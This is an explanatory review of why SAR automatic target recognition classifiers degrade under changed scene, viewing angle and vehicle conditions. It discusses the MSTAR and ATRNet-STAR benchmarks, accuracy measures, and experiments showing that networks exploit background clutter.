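# How learned radar and imagery target classifiers lose accuracy when operating conditions change

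## What is being measured when a target classifier is said to degrade?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns a class, such as a vehicle type, to an object in sensor data. Much of the public research on it uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from a moving antenna into an image, by day or night and through cloud. Trained analysts have traditionally read these images, but the radars now produce more than the available analysts can handle, according to *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022). Classifiers that learn from examples name the right vehicle about 99% of the time on the field's usual test. They make many more mistakes when the radar's angle, the vehicle or the ground beneath it changes, and engineers call this degradation. To judge a claim that a classifier degrades, a reader needs to know how the images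 form, what changed between training and test, and how the tester counted the mistakes.

Classification is the last stage of a working system. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which software discards the parts of a large scene that plainly hold no target, separates likely targets from false alarms, and then classifies what remains. A full scene may cover a square kilometre or more (Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*). The classifier receives only a chip, a small image of perhaps a few hundred square metres around one object. Its accuracy figure is therefore conditional on an earlier stage having found the vehicle and cut it out correctly.

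### How a vehicle appears in a radar image

A SAR sends out microwave pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse, but separating two objects at the same distance requires a long antenna. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite working at a wavelength of about 5 centimetres would need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. SAR instead records echoes with a short antenna at many points along the flight path, and a computer combines them as if one long antenna had received them all. One axis of the finished image is distance from the radar, the other is position along the flight path, and the brightness of a pixel is the strength of the echo from that spot.

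A radar measures distance as slant range, the straight line from the antenna to the object, so objects close to the flight path appear too close together in the image. Software can convert slant range to ground range, the distance along the ground, if it has the antenna's altitude.

A vehicle in a radar image looks little like a vehicle. Smooth metal mostly reflects the pulse away from the radar, like a tilted mirror, so it appears dim. Where two surfaces meet at a right angle, the pulse bounces off both and returns to the radar. *Overview of Synthetic Aperture Radar at Sandia National Laboratories* (Branch, 2016) shows this effect with a pole, which gives a strong return where it meets the ground. A tank or truck has several such corners, and each one makes a bright point.

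Radar engineers call these strong reflectors scattering centres. In the standard model, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, set out in their survey, the echo of the whole target is simply the sum of the echoes of its scattering centres:

E(f, φ) = E₁(f, φ) + E₂(f, φ) + … + E_N(f, φ)

Here f is the radar's frequency and φ the direction from which it views the target. The model treats a corner as a single point, whose echo fades only slowly as φ changes. The echo from a long straight edge contains the factor sinc((2πf/c) · L · sin(φ − φ₀)), where sinc(u) means sin(u)/u, L is the length of the edge, φ₀ the direction it faces and c the speed of light. This factor peaks when the radar faces the edge squarely and reaches zero when sin(φ − φ₀) = c/(2fL). For a two-metre edge and a radar at 9.6 gigahertz, the zero is less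 than half a degree from the peak. A real image combines echoes over a span of directions, which softens the effect, but the calculation explains why Zhou and colleagues warn that even fairly small changes in angle can alter which scattering centres dominate.

Two angles describe the radar's view of a target. Azimuth is the direction, around the full circle, from which the radar views it. Turning the vehicle exposes some corners to the radar and hides others behind the vehicle's body. Depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points. It also affects the scattering centres, and it governs two larger features of the image, shadow and layover.

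The radar shadow is the patch of ground behind the vehicle that the pulses cannot reach. It returns no echo, so it appears black, and its outline is often easier for a person to interpret than the bright points are. Raynal (2015), in *Leveraging the Information in the Shadows of Synthetic Aperture Radar*, explains that a shadow lengthens with the target's height and shortens as the radar looks down more steeply. Layover shifts tall parts of the target toward the radar in the image. The top of a turret is nearer to an airborne radar than the ground directly beneath it, so its echo arrives earlier and the image places it too close to the flight path. Anything else at the same distance from the radar appears in the same pixel.

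On level ground, a point at height h above the ground casts a shadow h/tan θ long at depression angle θ, and the image shifts the point toward the radar by h · tan θ. For a vehicle 2.5 metres tall this gives:

| Depression angle | Shadow length | Shift of the top toward the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 17° | 8.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

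Between depression angles of 15° and 17°, the shadow shortens by only about a metre and the shift of the target's top grows by only about ten centimetres. Between 15° and 60°, the shadow shrinks to less than a sixth of its length and the shift grows more than sixfold.

Clutter consists of the radar echoes from the ground and objects around the vehicle. Each pixel mixes echoes from many reflectors too small to resolve, which gives clutter a grainy texture called speckle. Speckle looks like noise, but according to NASA it repeats if the radar images the same ground under identical conditions.

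A visible-light camera records sunlight or lamplight reflected by the vehicle, so it needs illumination, and its images get worse when lighting or weather changes. An infrared camera records heat, so it works at night, but its picture depends on which parts of the vehicle are warm. Both produce outlines that an untrained person can usually recognise. Tall objects lean away from a camera but toward a radar, as Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* explains. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list sensitivity to viewpoint as a weakness of visible, infrared and radar images alike, because a recogniser needs many views of each target.

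### Stored templates, learned classifiers and distribution shift

Template matching is the older way to identify the vehicle in an image chip. In the version that Masarik and colleagues describe, software estimates which way the vehicle points, keeps only the brightest pixels and sorts their values into a few levels. It then compares the result with every stored template of roughly the same orientation. The software picks the vehicle type of the template with the highest correlation, and an engineer can look up which template that was.

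A learned classifier uses a neural network with many adjustable values, often millions, instead of such a list. Training runs labelled chips through the network and adjusts the values until the outputs match the labels. Masarik and colleagues built a hybrid that shows the difference. They set the network's starting values so that it carried out template matching, then trained it to adjust both the templates and the weight given to each score. After training, a strong resemblance to one class could count for or against another, whereas plain template matching uses only the highest score. The drawback of this flexibility is that training rewards anything that separates the classes, including clues in the background.

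Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a recognition method that relies on measured images can handle only the scenarios those images represent. They favoured a model-based approach, in which software uses a model of the target to predict how it would look under a hypothesised view. A learned classifier also depends on stored examples, because its training set serves as its reference library, the set of labelled target images, by class and angle, that a recognition system relies on.

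Statisticians call the general problem distribution shift: a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met later. In symbols,

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y)

where x is a chip, y is its true class, and P gives the probability of each combination. In most tests of target classifiers the list of classes stays fixed, and what shifts is the range of chips that each class produces. A T-72 tank at a 45° depression angle is still a T-72, but its chip may resemble nothing in the training set under that name. A test score estimates future accuracy only if the future chips come from the same distribution as the test chips.

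### Target, scene and sensor

Operating conditions are the state of the target, scene and sensor when an image is taken. Wise and colleagues use the same three categories but call the scene the "environment". Target conditions include the individual vehicle, its version, a turned turret or open hatch, and added equipment such as fuel barrels or reactive armour. Scene conditions include the ground, nearby trees and buildings, and anything that hides part of the vehicle. Sensor conditions include depression angle, resolution and the radar's frequency band. Azimuth is both a target and a sensor condition, because it changes when the target turns or the sensor moves around it.

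A standard operating condition (SOC) is a test on images taken under nearly the same conditions as the training images. An extended operating condition (EOC) is a test where at least one condition differs clearly from training. The term EOC goes back to MSTAR, the US Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme of the 1990s. Keydel and colleagues list the EOCs its planners chose to reflect the battlefield: a range of depression angles, changes in the antenna's sideways pointing angle, moved parts, altered configurations, partial concealment, and differences among vehicles of one type.

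Neither SOC nor EOC refers to a fixed set of tests. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes how independent evaluators within the programme tested systems regularly for three years and treated the choice of test conditions as a subject in its own right. Outside researchers have mostly designed their own tests from the released data. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count more than 17 kinds of SOC trial and more than 33 kinds of EOC trial in the literature. Some use real changes of angle or vehicle, while others digitally alter existing images by adding noise or covering part of the target. An EOC accuracy figure therefore means little unless the author states what changed and by how much. The test images are also public, so developers can see them while designing a method, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf consider unrealistic.

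### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

MSTAR now usually refers to the public image set that the programme left behind. An airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories collected the images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The radar worked in X band, at a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, and had a resolution of about 0.3 metres. The ten classes are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips in the release. Most papers give a total of 14,557, which leaves out images of an artificial test object called SLICY.

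In the standard ten-class SOC test, the classifier trains on 3,671 images at a 17° depression angle and is tested on 3,203 images at 15°. Some papers use one BMP-2 and one T-72 instead of three of each, which reduces the two sets to 2,747 and 2,425 images. Each of the other eight classes contains images of a single vehicle, so a high score on "BTR-70" shows that the classifier can recognise that particular BTR-70 again.

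Masarik and colleagues note that the two sets also share the same patches of ground, sensor and processing, and that the aircraft imaged the vehicles on successive passes. They conclude that nearly any reasonable technique should score above 99%. The dataset offers much less for testing larger changes of angle, since the usual 30° and 45° tests cover only three of the ten classes, the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23-4.

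Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced ATRNet-STAR as a successor. The dataset comes from China's National University of Defense Technology and covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks. A radar on a drone imaged them at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, with a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 metres, in X band and the shorter-wave Ku band. It recorded four polarisations, which are the combinations of horizontal and vertical waves sent and received. The five scenes are urban, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, though only 11 of the 40 types appear in woodland and on bare soil. Each vehicle sits off-centre in its chip by a random amount.

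Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the dataset's published size of 194,324 images counts each recording twice. The total adds 97,375 ground-range images to 96,949 slant-range images of the same recordings. The radar also recorded each view in four polarisations, so the dataset contains roughly 24,000 distinct views.

Liu and colleagues define seven official settings. The counts below are for ground-range images.

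| Setting | Training images | Test images | Training count | Test count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | random 70% | remaining 30% | 68,091 | 29,284 |
| SOC-50 | sample of the 40 types plus MSTAR's ten | other images of the same 50 types | 18,071 | 17,603 |
| EOC-Scene | sandstone, bare soil | urban, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 77,791 |
| EOC-Depression | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 22,520 | 74,855 |
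| EOC-Azimuth | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 18,636 | 78,739 |
| EOC-Band | X band | Ku band | 27,711 | 27,763 |
| EOC-Polarization | horizontal sent and received | the other three combinations | 24,361 | 73,014 |

The depression row differs from the original paper, which prints the same pair of numbers for the depression and polarisation settings, apparently by mistake. The figures here are sums of Shaya's counts for each angle.

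Three features of these settings affect any comparison between them. SOC-40 divides the images at random, so two polarisations of the same view, or near-identical views from neighbouring azimuths, can be split between the training and test sets, which makes it an easy baseline. The EOC settings train on far fewer images than SOC-40 does, and Liu and colleagues found in SOC-50 that accuracy falls steadily as the training set shrinks, so part of any drop from SOC-40 to an EOC setting may come from the smaller training set. In EOC-Scene, the drone imaged the urban vehicles at azimuth steps of about 5° and the sandstone and bare-soil vehicles at steps of 30°, so the test can include viewing directions, as well as backgrounds, that were missing from the training set.

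### Counting the mistakes

Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. The chance level is the share that uniform guessing would get right. It is 10% for MSTAR's ten classes, 2.5% for ATRNet-STAR's forty, and 9.1% in woodland, where only 11 types occur. An accuracy of 20% is poor on either dataset, but it is twice chance on MSTAR and eight times chance on ATRNet-STAR.

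The apparent size of a loss depends on the measure used. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has ten classes with 100 chips each. The classifier labels 990 of the 1,000 chips correctly under familiar conditions and 760 under changed conditions. Accuracy falls from 99% to 76%, a loss of 23 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original accuracy. Over the same change, the number of errors rises 24-fold, from 10 to 240. Someone who acts on the output used to get a wrong label once in a hundred chips and now gets one about every fourth chip.

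Falls in accuracy from 99% to 76% and from 90% to 67% are both 23 points, but errors grow 24-fold in the first case and only 3.3-fold in the second. Growth in errors describes the change that a user would notice, but it is unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the first classifier had started at 99.5%, the same final accuracy of 76% would mean a 48-fold increase, although the extra half point is only 16 of MSTAR's 3,203 test images. Reporting the accuracies before and after the change avoids the problem because readers can calculate either measure from them.

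A single accuracy figure also hides where the errors fall. A confusion matrix shows this, with one row for each true class and one column for each answer. Suppose that two of the ten classes in the example are similar tanks, and that the 240 errors look like this:

| True class | Labelled tank A | Labelled tank B | Labelled as one of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A (100 chips) | 40 | 50 | 10 |
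| Tank B (100 chips) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Other eight classes (800 chips) | 10 | 10 | 780, of which 680 correct |

Overall accuracy is still 76%, but accuracy for each tank is 40%, and a chip the classifier labels "tank A" is more likely to show tank B. The same output can be useless for telling tank A from tank B but good for telling whether a vehicle is a tank, since the classifier identifies 180 of the 200 tank chips as tanks.

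Unequal class sizes distort overall accuracy as well. In the standard MSTAR test, the BMP-2 and the T-72, with three vehicles each, supply 1,169 of the 3,203 test images, so two of the ten classes account for more than a third of the score. Averaging the per-class accuracies removes this effect.

All of these measures assume forced choice, where the classifier must pick one of the classes it trained on. Real chips often show objects that belong to none of those classes. Wise and colleagues ran a typical detector over 100 MSTAR background scenes, and it passed 1,160 chips that looked enough like targets, including trees, rocks, small buildings and fence corners. A ten-class classifier under forced choice would label every one of them a vehicle, and its published accuracy would not change, because the standard test contains no such chips. In the problem set that Wise and colleagues designed,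 even the truck and the bulldozer, two of the ten target classes in the standard test, are "confusers" that the software should reject.

The alternative is a "none of these" option, usually a confidence threshold below which the software declines to answer. Suppose the classifier in the example declines 300 of the 1,000 chips, including 180 of its 240 errors. It now answers 700 times and is right 640 times, which is 91% of its answers but only 64% of all chips. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only the 91% leaves out the 120 correct answers lost to the threshold. The option also works only if the confidence values are reliable. Wise and colleagues therefore score confidence separately, checking, for example, that about 80% of the chips given an 80% probability of being a target are targets.

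## How much of a high benchmark score comes from the way the images were collected?

A score of 99% on MSTAR shows that a classifier can separate ten sets of images. The sets differ in the ground as well as the vehicle, and the same patch of ground surrounds a given vehicle in both the training and test images, so a classifier can score well by recognising the ground. The standard test also keeps the depression angle nearly constant and centres every vehicle in its chip, neither of which is guaranteed in the field.

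Some researchers have stopped training on the 17° images for this reason. Banas, Hill and colleagues found in *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR* that the 17° and 15° sets are so similar that training on one and testing on the other gives an "overly optimistic" evaluation. They trained on simulated images instead. They also set all but the 500 brightest pixels of each chip to zero, which removes most of the ground.

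### Why the ground can identify the vehicle

MSTAR's vehicles stood on grass, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the grass's height, density and water content all affect the strength of the echo. If the BTR-70 stood on slightly wetter grass than the T-62, every BTR-70 chip has slightly different clutter from the T-62 chips, in both training and testing.

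The speckle may carry an even more specific clue, because it repeats when the radar images the same ground under the same conditions. The speckle of flat ground depends on the radar's frequency multiplied by the cosine of the depression angle. A resolution of 0.3 metres requires a bandwidth of about 500 megahertz, so around 9.6 gigahertz, a training image at 17° covers values of this product from 8.94 to 9.42 gigahertz, and a test image at 15° covers 9.03 to 9.51. The two ranges overlap by about four-fifths, so most of the speckle pattern should reappear in the test image if the grass did not move between passes. A test image at 30° covers 8.10 to 8.53 gigahertz, which does not overlap with the training range, so only the general brightness and texture of the ground could carry over.

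The azimuths match closely too. The smaller training set has about 275 chips per vehicle, or one every 1.3° around the circle, so nearly every test chip has a training chip taken from almost the same direction. This calculation shows what clues the images could contain, but nobody outside the programme can check it against the flight records. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the link between ground and vehicle are not public.

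### Naming vehicles from the grass around them

Researchers have known for two decades that several recognition methods reach high scores on MSTAR by using clutter that is identical in the training and test images. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004), in *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR*, and Schumacher and Schiller (2005), in *Non-Cooperative Target Identification of Battlefield Targets*, showed this and, according to Shaya, warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

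The 2004 paper compared MSTAR with a dataset from the British company QinetiQ, which Liu and colleagues list as having 4,006 images of nine vehicle types. The QinetiQ set has the same 0.3-metre resolution as MSTAR, but its targets are off-centre and its clutter is stronger. Because it is harder than MSTAR in several ways, a difference in accuracy between the two sets cannot show how much the ground alone contributed. The QinetiQ set is still a better guide to field conditions than MSTAR.

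In an operational system, vehicles would routinely be off-centre, because the software that finds a vehicle and cuts out the chip will not centre it perfectly. Developers can prepare a network for this by training it on randomly shifted copies of each chip. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues report in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that the same network scored 98.2% on the standard MSTAR test when trained with such copies and 95.5% without them. Shifting does not solve the background problem, because the ground moves along with the vehicle.

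Neural networks can also identify the vehicle from its background. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, trained one on MSTAR clutter alone and got more than 40% accuracy on ten classes, where chance is 10%. Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network pre-trained on photographs. Shaya set a central square of each chip to zero, in both training and testing, and trained a new network on the rest. The square was the same size in every chip, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Each result is an average of three training runs.

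| What ConvNeXt sees (MSTAR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole chip, 128 × 128 pixels | 99.1% |
| Only the ground outside a 64-pixel square | 74.9% |
| Only the ground outside a 96-pixel square | 73.3% |
| Only the central 64-pixel square | 98.5% |

With the 96-pixel square blank, only a frame 16 pixels wide remains, and the network still identifies the right vehicle almost three times out of four. However, the frame may include some of the vehicle's shadow as well as background. The vehicles are 6 to 10 metres long and fill about 40 pixels, so a pixel is about 0.2 metres wide and the frame begins 9 or 10 metres from the centre of the chip. At a depression angle of 15°, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow about 9 metres long, which could just reach the frame. Shaya also trained a small network from scratch, which scored 61.8% with the 96-pixel square blank and 39.9%, still four times chance,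 with a 112-pixel square blank. The larger square covers most shadows completely but also halves the visible ground, so either change could explain the drop.

The 98.5% result has the opposite problem, since the 64-pixel square includes a good deal of ground around a 40-pixel vehicle. *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning* (Heiligers and Huizing, 2018) used outlines of the vehicles instead of squares. According to Shaya, accuracy was 97.2% with the target alone and 77.0% with the shadow alone.

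Classification accuracy is about 73% using the ground alone and about 98% using the vehicle alone. The 99% score can't be divided into separate shares for the ground and the vehicle, because for most chips either one would have been enough to get the right answer.

### Whether an ordinary network uses the ground

A network given only the ground around a target has to classify from the ground, so its score shows that the ground contains a clue to the target's class. An ordinary network is given the whole chip and could ignore that clue. Researchers have to examine networks trained on complete chips to find out whether it does.

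One approach uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most raise a network's score for a class. Heiligers and Huizing used it and, by Shaya's account, found that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR classes. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) used Grad-CAM and two other explanation methods, and concluded that clutter played no role in their MSTAR network.

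Both studies could be right, since they used different networks, but maps of this kind are weak evidence either way. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, cite research showing that some widely used mapping methods give results that do not depend on what the network learned. They add that the maps for correctly and incorrectly classified images can look much the same.

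Altering the images and seeing how the classifier's output changes is more convincing. Belloni and colleagues trained a network on complete MSTAR chips, then tested it, without further training, on chips with parts set to black.

| What remains visible in the test chip | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Clutter and shadow | 27% |
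| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the target. A network that ignored the clutter would have lost little accuracy, so at first sight this network seems to have relied on it.

A network can fail on an image of a vehicle against a black background simply because the training set contains nothing like it. Belloni and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that hiding the shadow may do less harm because the shadow is already dark. They suggest filling the hidden areas with realistic clutter instead of black.

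The results by class need the same caution. With only clutter visible, the network still recognised 97% of the ZIL-131 trucks and 70% of the BTR-70s, but none of the T-62s or T-72s. The truck's 97% may not be evidence of a background clue, because Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may answer "ZIL" when it is uncertain, and a classifier that always answers "ZIL" will get every ZIL right. The BTR-70 result is better evidence of a background clue, because the network recognised only 6% of them when shown the target alone.

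For the 2S1 gun, accuracy was 3% with the target alone, 8% with the clutter alone and 97% with both. The network seems to have used some relation between the vehicle and the ground around it, perhaps their relative brightness.

Li and colleagues pursued this idea. They trained eight networks on complete MSTAR chips and divided the credit for each correct answer among target, clutter and shadow, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the three regions, and the payoff v is the network's score for the true class when only certain regions are visible. Faint random noise replaces the others. For the clutter C, with target T and shadow S, the formula is

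φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the rise in score when the clutter is added to nothing, to the target, to the shadow, or to both. The weights make the three regions' values add up to the total rise in score. The table gives each region's share of that rise, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
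|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |
| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |

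In four of the eight networks, ground clutter contributed more to the score than the vehicle did. The most accurate network relied on clutter the most, but AM-CNN relied on it the least and ranked third in accuracy, so the benchmark score does not show which networks depend on clutter. In seven of the eight, the strongest interaction was between clutter and vehicle, which together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the behaviour of the 2S1 in the masking experiment.

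The formula still has the problem of unfamiliar images, since noise patches are as unfamiliar to the network as black ones. The region outlines also come from 3D models that do not always match the real image, so some echoes from the vehicle may be counted as clutter.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues examined the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the ground around it. The ratio differed between classes but was similar in training and testing for each class, so a network could use it to identify the class. A-ConvNet relied on it so heavily that, for the four classes with the lowest ratios, the target region counted against the correct answer.

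Li and colleagues then rescaled the clutter in each chip to set a random signal-to-clutter ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, which makes the vehicle about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground whatever its class. The clutter then contributed a smaller share to the classification, which confirms that brightness was one of the clues. Networks with many adjustable values still relied on the clutter. Because rescaling leaves the ground's texture intact, Li and colleagues conclude that these larger networks had memorised the texture.

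Training choices also affect how much a network uses the ground. Li and colleagues found that starting from weights pre-trained on photographs reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's dependence on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%. When Belloni and colleagues trained without the shifted copies, their network seemed to rely more on the background than on the target for four of the ten classes. Differences like these may partly explain why Heiligers and Huizing reached the opposite conclusion from Panati and colleagues.

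The experiment that comes closest to answering this question leaves no part of the image blank. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter. Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The vehicles and their echoes were unchanged, so an ordinary network that had learned only the vehicle should have kept most of its accuracy. However, pasting a vehicle onto new ground can leave visible seams, which may explain part of the drop. Counting how often the wrong answer names the vehicle that originally stood on the new ground would help show whether the network had learned to associate vehicles with their backgrounds or was generally confused by the altered images.

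Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained two common networks on central squares of 40, 64, 88 and 128 pixels from MSTAR chips, masking the rest of each chip. Accuracy fell as the square grew and took in more ground. In Shaya's experiment, accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the whole chip than on the central square. The results differ on whether the ground helps a little or hurts, but in both studies a network could classify the targets without it.

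### The same shortcut on ATRNet-STAR

ATRNet-STAR includes several scenes and off-centre vehicles to avoid these weaknesses. To test whether this worked, Shaya applied the same masks to the 40-class standard test, SOC-40. The square was 80 pixels wide and followed the vehicle's position.

| What ConvNeXt sees (SOC-40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole chip | 90.8% |
| Only the ground outside the square | 63.3% |
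| Only the square with the vehicle | 87.3% |
| Only the position of the square | 5.2% |
| Chance | 2.5% |

The 90.8% is lower than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for ConvNeXt because Shaya limited training to 800 chips per class. In the last experiment, the network saw only a map of which pixels the mask covered, and it scored 5.2%. A vehicle's position in the chip therefore reveals a little about its type, but far less than the ground does.

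The background score of 63.3% is 25 times chance, compared with about seven times chance on MSTAR. The random split explains at least part of this, because a test chip often shows the same ground as a training chip, recorded at the same moment in another polarisation. Liu and colleagues also say that they did not move the vehicles often because of time and cost. If each vehicle stays in the same few parking places, the background can still help identify it, even when the dataset includes a variety of scenes.

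### What happens when the scene changes

Testing in new scenes shows how much the background clue helps outside the collection. ATRNet-STAR's official scene test, EOC-Scene, trains on sandstone and bare soil and tests on urban, factory and woodland scenes. The training images cover all four depression angles, so the accuracy loss is separate from the losses from angle changes that Shaya measured in other experiments. The ConvNeXt results follow.

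| What ConvNeXt sees | Training scenes, held-out images | All new scenes | Factory | Urban | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Only the square with the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Only the ground | 75.6% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Only the position of the square | 6.9% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

On new ground, the background-only network does little better than the one that sees only the position of the square. This also suggests that the vehicle's own shadow or stray echoes, which might be present in the "background", did not provide most of the 75.6%. If they had, the network should have kept more of its accuracy on new ground, since some of the vehicle's own signal remained useful there.

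Blanking out the ground raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in all three new scenes, so the ground was hurting the network that saw whole chips. That network was trained and tested on complete chips, as ordinary networks are, so the comparison is also evidence about them. The 8-point difference may not all come from a learned shortcut, however, because buildings and trees near a vehicle could also lower the accuracy of a network that had never learned to use the ground.

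Masking did not repair the larger loss. The network that saw only the vehicle's square fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. The square still includes some ground, because the median vehicle occupies a box of 45 by 45 pixels, less than a third of the square's area. New surroundings also change the vehicle's own echoes, which masking cannot undo. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and roadside trees can put a vehicle in radar shadow, and that trees can add their own echoes to the vehicle's through layover.

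The finer azimuth steps of the urban images may also be a cause, but probably not the main one. The drone imaged the factory vehicles at 30° steps, as in the training scenes, and accuracy on them was only about two points higher than in the urban scene.

The starting accuracy of 96.8% is also inflated. Shaya measured it on a held-out tenth of the training images. Each vehicle type has 384 images in the sandstone scene, covering 12 azimuths, 4 depression angles, 2 radar bands and 4 polarisations. If the tenth was chosen at random, nearly every held-out image had a counterpart in the training set showing the same vehicle from the same spot at the same moment, in another band or polarisation. The 74-point fall therefore combines the effect of new scenes with the loss of these near-copies. Separating the two would require a test on the old scenes from new directions.

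The official results of Liu and colleagues on the same split confirm how severe the change is, and they show which designs cope better.

| Network | SOC-40 | New scenes | Woodland only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| ResNet34 | 91.7% | 18.0% | 5.4% |
| VGG16 | 88.8% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| MS-CVNets | 80.9% | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% | 26.3% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 27.6% |

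The three best networks in new scenes all have a feature that may help them tell the vehicle from the ground. HDANet learns to outline the vehicle while it learns to classify it. MS-CVNets and LDSF use the phase of the echo as well as its strength, and LDSF also represents the vehicle as a structure of scattering centres. All three score lower than ConvNeXt on SOC-40, so choosing a network by its SOC-40 score would have meant picking one of the worst for new scenes. SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on radar images, scored 19.5% in new scenes. When Shaya ran the same controls on it, it relied on the background even more than ConvNeXt did.

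ConvNeXt's accuracy is 16.5% in the official benchmark and 22.8% in Shaya's experiment, and the gap is especially wide in woodland (4.2% and 20.0%). Differences in training probably explain part of it. The overall gap of 6 points is nearly as large as the 8 points gained by blanking out the ground. The 8-point gain is still credible because Shaya trained both networks the same way and the results varied by less than a point between runs. It brings an unmodified ConvNeXt to 30.8%, close to HDANet's 33.6%, the best official result.

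## How much accuracy is lost when the viewing angle changes?

Unlike a new scene, which mostly changes the vehicle's surroundings, a new viewing angle changes the echoes of the vehicle itself. Measured losses range from a couple of percentage points to more than three-quarters of the original accuracy, depending on the size of the change in angle and how many vehicle types the classifier must distinguish.

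### The MSTAR depression test

In the most common MSTAR test of a changed viewing angle, researchers train a classifier on images taken at a 17° depression angle and test it at 30° and 45°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed published results on this test in 2020 and reported an average accuracy of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°, so errors were about 13 times as frequent at 45° as at 30°.

Only one of the 18 methods behind these results is a plain convolutional network. Most use sparse representation, which rebuilds a test chip as a weighted sum of a few training chips and picks the class whose chips reproduce it best. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf think this smooths out small local changes in the echoes. Methods that match individual scattering centres lose more accuracy, because the centres change with depression angle. Fifteen of the 18 methods scored between 69% and 78% at 45°. The best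 scored 92% and the worst 36%.

The test has only three classes, so uniform guessing would get a third of the chips right. If a classifier recognises a share k of the chips and guesses on the rest, its accuracy with n classes is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

With three classes, an accuracy of 76.32% corresponds to a k of about 64%. Real classifiers do not divide chips cleanly into those they recognize and those they guess, but the formula shows why 76% on three classes is a weaker result than 76% on ten, where k would be about 74%.

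Some researchers add the T-72 tank, which makes four classes. The four-class test stops at 30°, and Dong and colleagues note that no other MSTAR class has images at that angle. The test can also change the vehicle as well as the angle. Dong and colleagues trained and tested on the same T-72, but *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) describes a test on a different T-72 from the one in the training set. The network in that test scored above 94% overall but did relatively badly on the T-72, for which both the angle and the vehicle were new.

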